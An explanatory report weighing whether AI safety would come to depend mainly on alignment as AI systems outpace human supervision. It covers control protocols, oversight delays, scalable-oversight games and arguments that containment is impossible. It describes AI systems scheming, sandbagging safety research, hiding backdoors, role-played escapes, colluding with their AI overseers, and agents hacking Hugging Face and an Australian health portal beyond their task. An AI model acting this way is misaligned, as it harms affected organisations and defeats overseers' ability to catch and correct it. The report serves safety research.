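# Whether AI safety would rest mainly on alignment if AI outpaces human control

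## Control, alignment and the claim that one must replace the other

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of that harm would come from people who misuse AI, and some could come from the systems themselves, if training left them with aims that nobody intended. Researchers have two broad kinds of protection against the second danger. *Alignment* means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend, even when nobody can check. *Control* means measures that should keep a system safe even if it is not aligned, such as monitoring, restricted access, containment and shutdown.

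Developers today use a mix of control and alignment, but some researchers doubt this can continue. They expect AI systems to become too fast and too capable for people to supervise, test and stop, and conclude that safety will then depend mainly on the systems' goals. Some critics think control can last, others think alignment is already close, and others think neither will be ready unless AI development slows down.

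### What the two words mean

An everyday example of alignment is a babysitter who puts the children to bed at eight because she wants what the parents want, and who would do so with or without a camera in the living room. Alignment is about aims rather than skill, so she may still burn the supper. An example of control is a bank that counts every till at closing time and requires two employees' keys to open the vault, so that it may lose nothing even if it has unknowingly hired a thief.

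Control and alignment can each exist without the other. Parents with a good babysitter and no camera have alignment without control. The evening goes well, but if they had chosen badly, they would have found out too late. A bank with a thief on its staff has control without alignment, and its money is safe as long as the thief isn't clever enough to get around its procedures.

The obvious definitions of alignment and control overlap. Xu, in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, described alignment as ensuring that AIs "do what you want them to do", and control as ensuring that if they don't, you are still all right and can use them for productive work. A commenter objected that a well-guarded system also does what you want, which would make control a part of alignment. The commenter proposed defining alignment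 by what a system tries to do, or by what it would do in any surroundings. The definition above uses the word "try" for this reason.

Another reply in the thread classified the reasons for feeling safe instead of the research, since much research, such as the study of a model's internal workings, serves both alignment and control. One reason is that the AI *wouldn't* do bad things, and the other is that it *couldn't* do them without getting caught. AXRP's episode *27* (2024), a podcast interview with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the group behind much of the recent work on control, draws nearly the same contrast. *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a dialogue in which Greenblatt takes part, describes Redwood's approach as seeking safety on the assumption that AIs are misaligned and actively scheming against human interests.

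Nobody has to choose between control and alignment while both are available. Xu compares relying on alignment alone to a hedge fund that interviews carefully for loyalty but lets its staff take the trading strategies home on a USB stick, which every other fund would consider foolish.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call alignment with the developer "sufficient but not necessary for control". An aligned system will let its developers steer it, but developers might also manage to steer an unaligned one with enough safety measures. By "control" they mean that developers can predict and steer the system, not the measures that might bring this about. A system with the right aims could therefore remain steerable after every monitor and lock had stopped working, which is what people hope for when they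 propose that alignment should take over from control measures.

### Bostrom's division

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the book's ninth chapter, he starts from two agency problems. The first is an old one, in which the sponsor of an AI project has to get employees to carry out the sponsor's wishes. The second is new, and arises because the developer has to get the AI to carry out the developer's wishes. Bostrom thinks that watching how the AI behaves will not solve the second problem, because a system with bad aims and enough understanding would behave well until it no longer needed to.

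That leaves two families of methods. *Capability control* restricts what the AI can do, and the EA Forum, in its wiki entry on the term, lists four kinds:

- boxing, which confines the system and its channels to the outside world;
- incentive methods, which place it where cooperation serves its own ends;
- stunting, which limits its abilities or its information;
- tripwires, which test for signs of danger and shut the system down on finding them.

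*Motivation selection* shapes what the AI aims to do. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* again lists four kinds. Developers could write the goals or rules down directly, keep the system's ambitions small ("domesticity"), or give it a procedure for working out what it ought to value ("indirect normativity"). They could also start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent ("augmentation").

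Capability control corresponds fairly well to what this report calls control, and motivation selection to alignment. In the book, Bostrom's "control problem" covers both, so alignment is one way of solving it.

According to a 2014 essay by the philosopher John Danaher for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Nick Bostrom holds that methods for limiting an AI's capabilities or shaping its values must be in place before it reaches superintelligence, because afterwards it could have a decisive strategic advantage over humans. A blogger's 2020 reading notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* report that, by the twelfth chapter, he considers capability control only a temporary solution. People cannot restrain a superintelligence for ever, on this account, so they should try to give it values that it will act on by itself. The claim that alignment must replace control is in this sense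 at least as old as the book.

### The argument in five premises

Its defenders seldom set the argument out in full. One way to reconstruct it:

1. Control works only while overseers, human or artificial, can see what a system does, judge it, and stop it in time.
2. As AI systems become faster and more capable, overseers lose the ability to do these things.
3. No other safeguard takes control's place.
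4. Safety then rests on what the systems are trying to do.
5. Developers must therefore achieve alignment, and verify it, before control fails.

Only the first three premises are independent claims. Premise 4 is inferred from them, and premise 5 adds a deadline on the ground that people who can no longer stop a system can no longer repair its aims either. The argument also depends on an unlisted assumption that somebody will build these systems. Anyone who thinks governments or companies could decline to build them can accept every listed premise and still reject the conclusion that safety depends entirely on alignment.

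Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the problem at OpenAI, made a version of the argument based on rapid AI progress in the *Superalignment* chapter of Situational Awareness (2024). He expected AI systems that do AI research to take the field from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman systems in perhaps less than a year. People would then be like first graders trying to supervise people with several doctorates, and would be "entirely reliant on trusting these systems", including for reports of what the systems were doing. He thought the technical problem was solvable, but worried that such a fast transition would leave hardly any time to discover where current methods fail and fix them.

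Hardly anyone disputes that premise 1 holds for monitoring and shutdown. It fits boxing and stunting less well, since a computer without a network connection stays unconnected whether or not anyone is watching. But a confined system is useful only if it produces some output. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examines one of the most confined cases, an AI that can only answer questions. It finds that such a system is strictly safer than an unconfined one and allows further layers of precaution, but is still not particularly safe, because the people who read the answers remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering or may come to depend on them. Premise 1 therefore still applies to confined systems, since people must monitor the answers even if the confinement itself may not need monitoring.

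Most of the open disagreement is about premise 2, that speed and capability take these conditions away. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope denied something close to it in an essay titled *AI is easy to control*, though their "control" covers training a system as well as guarding it. They claimed, among other things, that black-box methods, which use only a system's inputs and outputs, are sufficient. A reply, *quick takes on ai is easy to control*, compares this to training squirrels to reproduce, noting how well they do it, and asking who can say whether they would invent birth control if they had the chance. Squirrels are not clever enough to invent it, so its absence is almost no evidence about what cleverer animals would do. This inference seems right. It shows that good behaviour so far is a poor guide to how more capable AI systems will behave, but not that they will behave differently.

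Uuk and colleagues write that "sufficient safety measures" might hold an unaligned system, but they add in a note that sufficiency depends on how capable the system is, and that the literature disagrees about whether any measures could be sufficient for a highly capable one. Their own review covers the related question of whether AI systems have the properties that would make control necessary. They rated 19 empirical studies of eight such properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and judged the evidence for loss of control to be "weakly plausible". That label grades the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. Most of the evidence pointed towards the danger, but it came from artificial settings and from models released up to mid-2025. A sceptic can therefore fairly say that nobody has demonstrated the problem to a high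 standard, but the review gives little reassurance about the systems that premise 2 describes, which nobody could test because they did not exist.

Opponents of premise 3 include everyone who would replace lost control with law, hardened infrastructure or a halt to development. In the thread under Xu's post, a defender of control names two ways forward that do not require solving alignment first. One is to gain time, for instance by pausing once very capable systems are close and the danger is easier to demonstrate. The other is to work on emulated human minds, which the commenter calls difficult but maybe doable.

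Few people who grant the first three premises reject premise 4, but it is less all-or-nothing than it sounds. Xu points out that alignment comes in degrees, and that systems need only be aligned enough for the work they are given. A system that drafts proofs for a checker to verify does not need to be as well aligned as one that runs a power grid.

People who think alignment is close doubt that there is much risk of missing the deadline in premise 5, while advocates of a slowdown accept the deadline but want to postpone it. The meaning of "achieved" also matters, because definitions vary in how much they require. Joe Carlsmith's, for example, requires that people avoid a takeover by AI and also obtain the main benefits of superintelligence.

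### What people who work on control concede

One might expect researchers on control to be the natural opponents of premise 2. Mostly they are not. Shlegeris gave rough personal odds in *AI Control*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published, that AI systems would be scheming, in other words secretly working against the people who run them:

| Capability of the system | Chance that it is scheming |
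|---|---|
| Can speed up AI research and development tenfold | 20% |
| Can make the best humans obsolete at every task | 35% |
| Built with a million times more effective compute than that | 55% |

("Effective compute" is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.) He attributed most of the risk to the two more capable kinds of system, and said that the work he was presenting "basically doesn't help at all" with the most capable kind. By his own estimates, then, control stops working for the systems most likely to scheme.

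Greenblatt drew the boundary a little lower when another commenter on Xu's post asked which systems control was for. He listed AIs about as smart as decent software engineers, AIs that nearly dominate top human scientists, and AIs qualitatively smarter than any human by a small amount. He wrote that control is likely breaking down by the last of these, unless it proves quite easy or is implemented very well. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's plan for guarding its internal AI agents, also states: "We do not expect AI control to be sufficient for safety alone nor indefinitely".

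These researchers want control to provide time and labour. If developers can safely get work out of AI systems they do not trust, they can use some of that work to produce systems they do trust. The target in the thread is an AI that outperforms top human experts and is aligned well enough that people would defer to it on hard questions, including what to do about even more capable AI. This softens premise 5 considerably, because developers would only have to align a system somewhat better than the best human experts before control fails, and could align a vastly superhuman one later.

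Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, doubts that the plan would work. He argues in the thread that controlled but unaligned AIs would help only with the parts of alignment that are easy to verify, leaving the philosophically confusing parts as the bottleneck. People would then use these AIs to control more powerful successors, and the arrangement would become more fragile with each round. He also argues that better control makes AI more commercially useful, which speeds up the race and makes a pause harder to reach. The reply was that plenty of helpful alignment research has no such conceptual bottleneck, and that control research is unlikely to accelerate AI by much. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also argues against relying on control in place of alignment. Neither side supposes that control can hold a superintelligence, but they disagree about how valuable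 the period in which control does work would be.

### Three versions of the claim

"Safety will rest on alignment" can mean that alignment would be the only safeguard, the main one, or one of several necessary safeguards. The premises support these readings to very different degrees.

Alignment would be the sole safeguard only if premise 3 held in full, so that monitoring, access limits, law and secure infrastructure together added nothing significant. Aschenbrenner comes close to this view when he describes the end of an intelligence explosion, the rapid run of AI-driven research that he fears. For the systems at the start, however, he expects human evaluation, assisted by AI, to help ensure safety.

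The claim that alignment would be the main safeguard is weaker than the claim that it must replace control. Control might still catch weaker or clumsier systems and make misconduct harder, but it would no longer compensate for bad aims in the most capable ones. Redwood and Google DeepMind both concede that they expect control to fail at some level of capability, which supports most of this weaker claim. Their concessions don't settle whether something other than alignment could then serve as the main safeguard.

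One view is that several safeguards are all necessary, so alignment does not replace the others. The half of Bostrom's agency problem that discussions of AI tend to skip supports this view, because even if an AI is perfectly aligned with its developer, everyone else still has to ask whether the developer means them well. Aschenbrenner himself thinks misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI. Xu's practical advice also fits this view, at least for now, since he guessed that the safety researchers reading his post should split about equally between alignment and control.

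Safety could rest on both control and alignment for AIs around the level of human experts, mostly on alignment for AIs somewhat beyond that level, and only on alignment for AIs far beyond it. These three views are consistent because they concern different systems. Much of the argument over whether control "works" seems to come from people who have different levels of capability in mind. They would still have to argue about how long AI development stays at each level.

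## How machine speed outruns human supervision

An AI system could escape its overseers' control by being faster than they are, even if it is no cleverer. It could do a month's work before they had finished reading the first day's. Speed is in this respect a simpler threat to control than capability, and much of the argument about it rests on comparing how long the system takes to act with how long its overseers take to respond.

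After an AI system takes a harmful action, a person or a monitoring program has to notice it, investigators have to work out what happened, someone with authority has to decide what to do, and someone has to carry out the decision. The system can keep working during all four steps.

Organisations are often slow to notice intruders, even human ones. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, cites security figures in which organisations detect only about 43% of breaches themselves. That share has hardly changed in a decade, although the lag before detection has fallen from about 205 days to about 11. Investigators then have to work out what the system was doing. A log may show that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) opened a file but not why, so they must infer the purpose from hundreds or thousands of small steps. Someone with the authority to shut down an expensive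 project then has to make the decision, and that person may be asleep and will want to rule out a false alarm. Stopping the system also takes time, because somebody has to find every machine and password it is using, and nobody can recall what it has already sent elsewhere.

These delays add up because people must notice an incident before they can decide what to do about it. A developer that cut detection time from eleven days to one minute would still face a week's delay if the investigation took a week. The amount the system does in the meantime is roughly its speed multiplied by the total delay.

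### An executive at one-fiftieth speed

Anthony Aguirre gives an example of this multiplication in *Control Inversion*, a study his organisation announced in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI newsletter November 2025* (2025). Clark (2025) retells it in *Import AI 435*. A chief executive runs a company but lives at one-fiftieth of its speed, so several working weeks pass for the company whenever the executive sleeps.

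If the executive is away for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, which is about 17 days of work around the clock or ten 40-hour working weeks. To supervise as closely as an ordinary manager who is away overnight, the executive would have to be back within ten minutes.

The staff in the example mean well. They work around the executive because waiting for each answer would delay everything, and they gradually move more decisions to people who can make them at the company's pace. Overseers could therefore lose control of a fast system even if it had no wish to escape them. Aguirre makes the same point elsewhere with a loyal AI whose creator is a potted fern that can answer one question a week. Even a devoted AI would have to make a great many decisions alone, and Aguirre asks whether the fern would really be in control.

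The factor of fifty is an assumption. The fern example starts from a system ten times as fast as a person, which would turn an eight-hour absence into a little over three days. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, writes of superintelligent systems that could operate "hundreds of times faster", and at 200 times the same absence would last more than two months. The analogy also speeds up the company's customers and suppliers, who in reality would keep responding at their usual rate, so it fits a company that writes software better than one that builds bridges.

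Having many agents makes human supervision difficult in much the same way as speed does. Anthropic gave a figure of 30,000 agents in September 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that each needed five minutes of human review for every hour it worked. That would keep 2,500 reviewers busy at any moment, and round-the-clock coverage would take about 10,500 employees working 40-hour weeks. Five minutes an hour is also fairly light supervision. If each agent did fifty hours' worth of human work in an hour, a reviewer would have five minutes to judge more than a working week's output.

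The calculation shows only that companies could not hire enough people to keep checking everything. Nobody proposes to supervise agents this way. Developers can instead review a sample, or have other AI systems do the first reading.

### Two incidents in 2026

OpenAI's agents caused two incidents in mid-2026, and their dates can be used to check how long the steps take in practice. In June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. In July, agents in an internal security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

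| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First known action | 9 July | 19 June |
| The affected organisation noticed | About 11 July | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI noticed | 19 July (its own systems), 20 July (Hugging Face) | By 12 August |
| Containment | Attack ended 13 July; OpenAI began revoking credentials on 19 July | Staff began checking the weakness on 14 September |

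Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of 163 an hour. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which puts detection at about 11 July. At the average rate, those two days left room for nearly 8,000 further actions. (Accounts of the attack's length differ, partly because Hugging Face later corrected its own figure, as Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out.)

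In this case, it took longer to understand the attack than to stop it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day, still unaware that its own agents were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI identified an attack on its internal systems and started investigating. It connected the two attacks on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

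The agents were still at work inside OpenAI's testing environment on 19 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Someone at OpenAI had noticed warning signs much earlier, but the company did not yet understand them. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review leaves out the week in which OpenAI itself was slow.

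The Medicare delays were far longer. According to documents set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had recorded the entry by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a search through billions of past agent runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to email the Australian agency that runs Medicare. The email sat for almost 36 hours in a public tip-off inbox that staff read once a day, and a weekend passed before they began checking whether the weakness was real. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from first access to notification, using 18 June as the start because of the time difference. Nobody had stopped the agent, because nobody had known about the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister said the investigation would also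 look at why government systems had failed to detect it.

I think most readers would say these dates only partly support the claim that machine speed outruns people, and the Medicare case supports it least.

Almost none of its 84 days resulted from the agent's speed. A slow human intruder might also have gone unnoticed, and OpenAI could have saved four weeks by writing in August. The Hugging Face case fits the claim better, because thousands of actions could occur between detection and the end of the attack. Both cases show that the human steps currently take days or months, which gives a faster system a lot of time to act, but also that much of this delay is avoidable.

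### When growth speeds up and correction does not

Companies will probably remove some of that slack. They would also have to shorten their delays as quickly as AI development shortens everything else. EleutherAI's 2026 model helps show what happens if they don't. David Johnston wrote most of it, with substantial help from AI systems.

The model divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct the next generation of systems, while uncooperative labour makes those systems harder to oversee. Each kind of labour tends to produce more of itself.

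| Symbol | Meaning | Central estimate today |
|---|---|---|
| u | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 5% |
| L | Leakage: uncooperative output that people and cooperative AI produce by accident | About 6% of their effort |
| k | How well uncooperative labour reproduces itself, compared with cooperative labour | 1 (equally well) |
| b | Known faults that nobody has fixed yet | 44% of known faults |
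| s | Known faults that developers have fixed | 56% of known faults |
| e | Ways for misbehaviour to escape notice | As large as b and s together |
| ρ | Rate at which developers fix known faults | 1.27 |
| γ | Rate at which new systems replace old ones | 1.75 |

With slightly simplified symbols, the main equations are:

u′ = γ(N/F − u)

N = (1 − x)(L + k·u)

x = s/(b + s + e)

Here F is all new AI-building output, N is the uncooperative part of it, and x is the fraction of misbehaviour that existing fixes intercept, about 28% today. In the first equation, the uncooperative share moves towards N/F, its share of new output. The second equation gives N as the output from accidents and self-reproduction, minus what the fixes catch.

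Two more equations describe repair, with M standing for newly documented faults:

b′ = M/F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

Monitoring adds faults to b, and repair moves them from b to s at the rate ρ. A similar equation governs e, which grows because more automation creates new ways to fail and because uncooperative labour works on evading the monitors. As AI labour grows, all of these stocks shrink relative to it, so developers have to keep finding and fixing faults just to stay where they are.

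The prime marks stand for change per unit of growth in AI labour, not per month, so the speed of growth cancels out and does no damage by itself in this model. If building, monitoring and repair all go twice as fast, the world passes through the same states in half the time.

Under EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that it somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. EleutherAI also ran the model many times, drawing seven of its parameters at random from plausible ranges. The share stayed below 10% in 35% of these runs. In the runs that ended above 20%, the share passed 20% a median of about 1.4 years after AI labour matched human labour, and within about five months in the fastest quarter.

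The cancelling works only if repair speeds up along with everything else. EleutherAI estimated ρ by dividing the time in which AI labour doubles, about five months, by the time in which known kinds of misbehaviour fall by half, about four months judging by successive Anthropic model reports. If the doubling time halved to two and a half months while repair still took four, ρ would drop to about 0.63, and the proportion of known faults that developers have fixed at any one time would fall from 56% to 39%. EleutherAI reports that letting ρ fall below its central value leads to full takeover by uncooperative labour in the run. This can happen without the AI systems becoming any more cunning or worse disposed.

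EleutherAI estimates a doubling time of three to seven months. A three-month doubling time would lower ρ to about 0.76, but EleutherAI held ρ at 1.27 in every sampled world. The 35% figure therefore excludes the possibility that growth outruns repair, and would presumably be lower if the sampling had included it.

Other assumptions make the model too gloomy. It assumes that all misbehaviour spreads to later systems, which EleutherAI concedes is not true today. If only a tenth of it spread, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. The model also leaves out any response by companies or governments, although a visible rise in misbehaviour would probably provoke one, and AI systems might speed up repair by doing it themselves. Several important values, including leakage and the ease of evading monitors, rest on weak evidence. The model is therefore a poor forecast, but it does show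 that speed becomes dangerous when correction still happens at a human pace and growth no longer does.

### Stops that work at machine speed

One way to reduce the delay is to stop AI systems automatically, without waiting for a person. A program can block an action or cut off a system's access in a fraction of a second, much as a bank's computers decline a suspicious card payment without staff approval. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that guardrails the company uses in production would have identified the July incident as unsafe. If this is right, much of the delay was avoidable. But the company responsible made this judgement in hindsight, and guardrails protect only the places where somebody has installed them.

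Automatic stops work well for violations that people can specify beforehand, such as contacting an unapproved address, exceeding a budget or doing something that resembles a known attack. They are much less reliable for determining whether an unfamiliar action is appropriate. For example, an agent researching medical spending has good reason to visit a government statistics site, so a rule would have to distinguish pages meant for the public from files that are reachable but not meant to be public. Harm can also come from a series of steps that would each pass inspection. In the tests EleutherAI cites, monitors caught between about 30% and 90% of agents pursuing hidden side tasks, depending on what the monitors could see.

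In EleutherAI's model, raising the repair rate, ρ, about sixfold is enough alone to keep the uncooperative share below 10%. Even an extremely high repair rate only lowers the share to about 8%, because developers cannot fix what they have not observed. About three times as much monitoring would also bring it below 10%.

People still have to review a monitor's false alarms. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each of the 30,000 agents takes 100 actions an hour and that a monitor wrongly stops one action in a thousand. It would raise 3,000 false alarms an hour, and at five minutes each, reviewing them would occupy 250 people. That is a tenth of the earlier figure, but it rises as the agents get faster.

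Developers could also require an agent to wait for a person's approval before taking certain actions. A slow overseer would then delay the work without losing control, and the executive in *Control Inversion* would return to find the company idle instead of ten weeks ahead. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that such requirements hold back the fastest systems most. A human team that works on a problem for ten months and waits two months for permission spends a sixth of its time waiting, while a system that solved the problem in a day and waited the same two months would spend nearly all its time waiting. The paper adds that important experiments take months or years however clever the experimenter is, so even a superintelligence would gain competence in "an explosion in slow motion".

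This is a good objection where a system needs laboratories, factories or permits. It is weaker for software, where the experiment may be a program that runs in seconds, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no laboratory. Waiting for approval also holds up more work as systems get faster. If a system works at fifty times human speed, it could do fifty hours of human work in the hour an overseer spends deliberating. A company whose competitors have stopped asking for approval will be tempted to approve requests in bulk, or to stop asking as well. An overseer with unlimited patience would still have to understand the request well enough to know when to refuse it.

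## How a capability gap weakens checking

How much an overseer has to understand to check work depends on the kind of work. Someone who could never have found a mathematical proof can often follow it line by line, and a computer can mechanically verify a proof written in a formal language. Someone who can't program can still run a test suite, a set of inputs with known correct outputs, to see whether a new program passes. In cases like these, a system can be far more capable than its overseer without being much more able to get bad work accepted.

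A long research plan is hard to check. Suppose an AI system proposes a three-year programme to develop a better battery. A reviewer can check the arithmetic and the references, but the plan's value depends on things like which experiments it leaves out, and the reviewer must know the field about as well as the AI does to notice a missing experiment. The surest check is to carry out the plan, but that takes three years, and a bad result might come from a bad plan or bad luck.

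People mostly want very capable AI for work they can't do themselves, and much of that work is more like the battery plan than the proof. So is AI safety research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, gives the example of a model that deliberately does poor safety research. Someone who saw only the model's actions would struggle to tell whether it was holding back or wasn't good enough. By contrast, highly destructive actions in OpenAI's tests usually look incriminating by themselves. Checking is therefore weakest when work is worse than it could have been but shows no obvious sign of it.

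Test suites have a smaller version of the same weakness. They cover only what somebody thought to test, so a program can pass every test and still contain a hidden fault.

### Measuring the gap with games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to catch or stop an opponent called the Houdini. To score the players they used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

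p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here p is the Guard's chance of winning, G is its rating and H is the Houdini's rating. Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins about 9% of games.

Each model had a separate rating for each role in each game. The researchers measured a model's general capability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which of two chatbots' answers people prefer. A 400-point gap in general capability means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer roughly ten times out of eleven.

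The two kinds of rating need not rise together. Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise with general capability, and level off once the model plays perfectly. For example, two superintelligent players of noughts and crosses would always draw. The researchers confirmed this pattern in a simple counting game, then turned to four games meant to resemble oversight.

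| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains from general capability | Estimated Guard success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two opposed debaters is right | The judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | Mostly the Houdini | 10.0% |
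| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping, in a role-play | The Guard | 9.4% |

Debate provides hardly any oversight, even though it looks like the exception, because its 51.7% is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin.

Engels and colleagues estimated these percentages from lines fitted to the game results, assuming that developers would bridge the gap in whatever number of stages worked best. At each stage, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer in the next. Suppose a Guard wins half its games against a Houdini 800 points more capable, and ten out of eleven when the gap is 400. Two stages of 400 points would then both succeed about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a single stage of 800. In games that favour the Houdini, one stage is best because further stages mostly add chances to fail.

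The games test only whether a Guard can catch or stop its opponent, but the next stage of the chain also needs that opponent to be trustworthy, and so aligned. This method for keeping control of stronger systems therefore depends on alignment succeeding at every link.

Even a small failure rate matters if developers have to repeat the process and can't recover from a failure. Under Engels and colleagues' formula, a 1% chance of permanent failure each month would leave a 50% chance of still having control after about 69 months.

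Some results are more encouraging than the percentages. In three of the four games, Guards gained more from general capability than Houdinis did, so oversight would get easier if both sides improved while the gap stayed the same. Backdoor Code showed the opposite trend, but this was because more capable models were better at writing hidden faults that worked. They were no better at hiding a working fault from the Guard. Developers may also be able to choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer, much as a tax authority makes its work easier by requiring receipts.

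The games can't show how often oversight would succeed in a real company. The Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers had told them to. In Wargames, the AI only role-played an escape, and a third language model decided whether it had succeeded. The faults hidden in the code were often obvious to people, while a real attacker could spread one across many files. Debate assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other, but capable systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. The models tested were also much less capable than those of late 2026. The study still supports the conclusion that the effect of a capability gap varies a great deal with the task. In these four tasks, a gap of 400 points was enough to make the overseer's success unlikely or close to chance.

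### A proof that containment is impossible

Some researchers have tried to settle the matter with mathematics instead. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2021, argue that no method could contain a superintelligence even in principle. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run for ever, and Turing showed that no program can tell which will happen for every possible program and input. The argument then goes as follows:

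1. Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker, which could take any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T, with any input. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if T finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
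4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes.
5. This would work for every T and every input, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that this is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a general-purpose computer can run. They define containing it as stopping it whenever it would harm people and letting it act otherwise. This would require a perfect harm checker, which they argue cannot exist, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

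The proof works, but it supports much less than the title claims. It shows that no checker can be right about every program, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. Anyone can see that a program that prints the date and stops is harmless. The paper's own comparison, the "busy beaver", illustrates the difference. This is, roughly, the program of a given size that writes the most before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2016 nobody knew for certain which program was the busy beaver for five internal states. But an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case in 2024.

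The definition of containment is also very demanding, since the checker must never stop a harmless program. The theorem does not rule out a cautious checker that blocks every program it cannot prove safe. This checker would block many harmless programs, but it would let no harmful ones through.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They reply that methods for proving programs safe work only on very restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. They may well be right, but this is a prediction about engineering that the theorem doesn't imply, so it needs support from evidence about what such methods can do.

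Anyone who wants alignment to replace control has a further reason not to rely on the proof. It is a special case of Rice's theorem, under which no general test exists for any property of what programs do if some programs have the property and others lack it. Being aligned is such a property on most definitions, so if the lack of a general test ruled out control, it would also rule out verified alignment. In practice, developers don't need a general test for either, only good reasons to trust the particular system they are working with. Computability theory doesn't settle whether a less capable overseer can obtain those reasons.

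### What an AI is able to do and what it wants to do

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates an AI's motivations from its options. In his account, an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best cooperative one. His "motivation control" and "option control" roughly match Bostrom's motivation selection and capability control. Option control includes making cooperation more attractive, for instance by offering the AI a deal.

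He thinks the main obstacle to restricting an AI's options is that it might use superhuman strategies. People could not have thought of some of these strategies, so nobody would have blocked them in advance. Others they could not recognise as dangerous even while watching them unfold. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster sees every move but may have lost the game several moves before realising it.

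Carlsmith lists four other problems that make this one worse: the shortage of oversight, the delay in responding to a fast system, the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reason, and the possibility that they will work against their overseers. The shortage matters more when an attempt requires few bad actions. If overseers check one action in a hundred at random, a system that needs only five bad actions has about a 95% chance that none of them will be checked. For a system that needs 500, the chance is less than 1%. Carlsmith regards shortage and delay as less fundamental than the other problems, since more computing power allows more and faster automated checks. But more computing power won't provide a check that recognises a superhuman strategy unless somebody knows how to build one.

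One hypothesis is that only a superintelligent agent could stop another. If so, people would have to use superintelligent agents as guards, and the guards could cooperate with the agents they were guarding to take over. Carlsmith finds the hypothesis plausible enough to worry about but not obviously true, and he doesn't rule out preventing such cooperation.

In his more recent analysis, Carlsmith makes a weaker claim. He expects that blocking superhuman strategies will require help of superhuman quality, but thinks this help could come from many weaker or more specialised AI systems working together, perhaps with people. A large engineering firm can check a bridge design that no single employee fully understands, which is some reason to think such an arrangement could work.

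Oversight then depends heavily on whether the AI helpers are trusted, meaning developers can safely assume they aren't scheming. Carlsmith thinks oversight could do a great deal to restrict even a superintelligence if trusted helpers can be combined into a good enough overseer. If developers have to use untrusted helpers, such as a second copy of the system being supervised, he calls the situation "extremely dicey". Developers can plant bad work to see whether an overseer reports it, but a superintelligence might find ways of colluding with its overseer that people couldn't recognise either. Developers would then face the same problem in checking the overseer as in checking the superintelligence.

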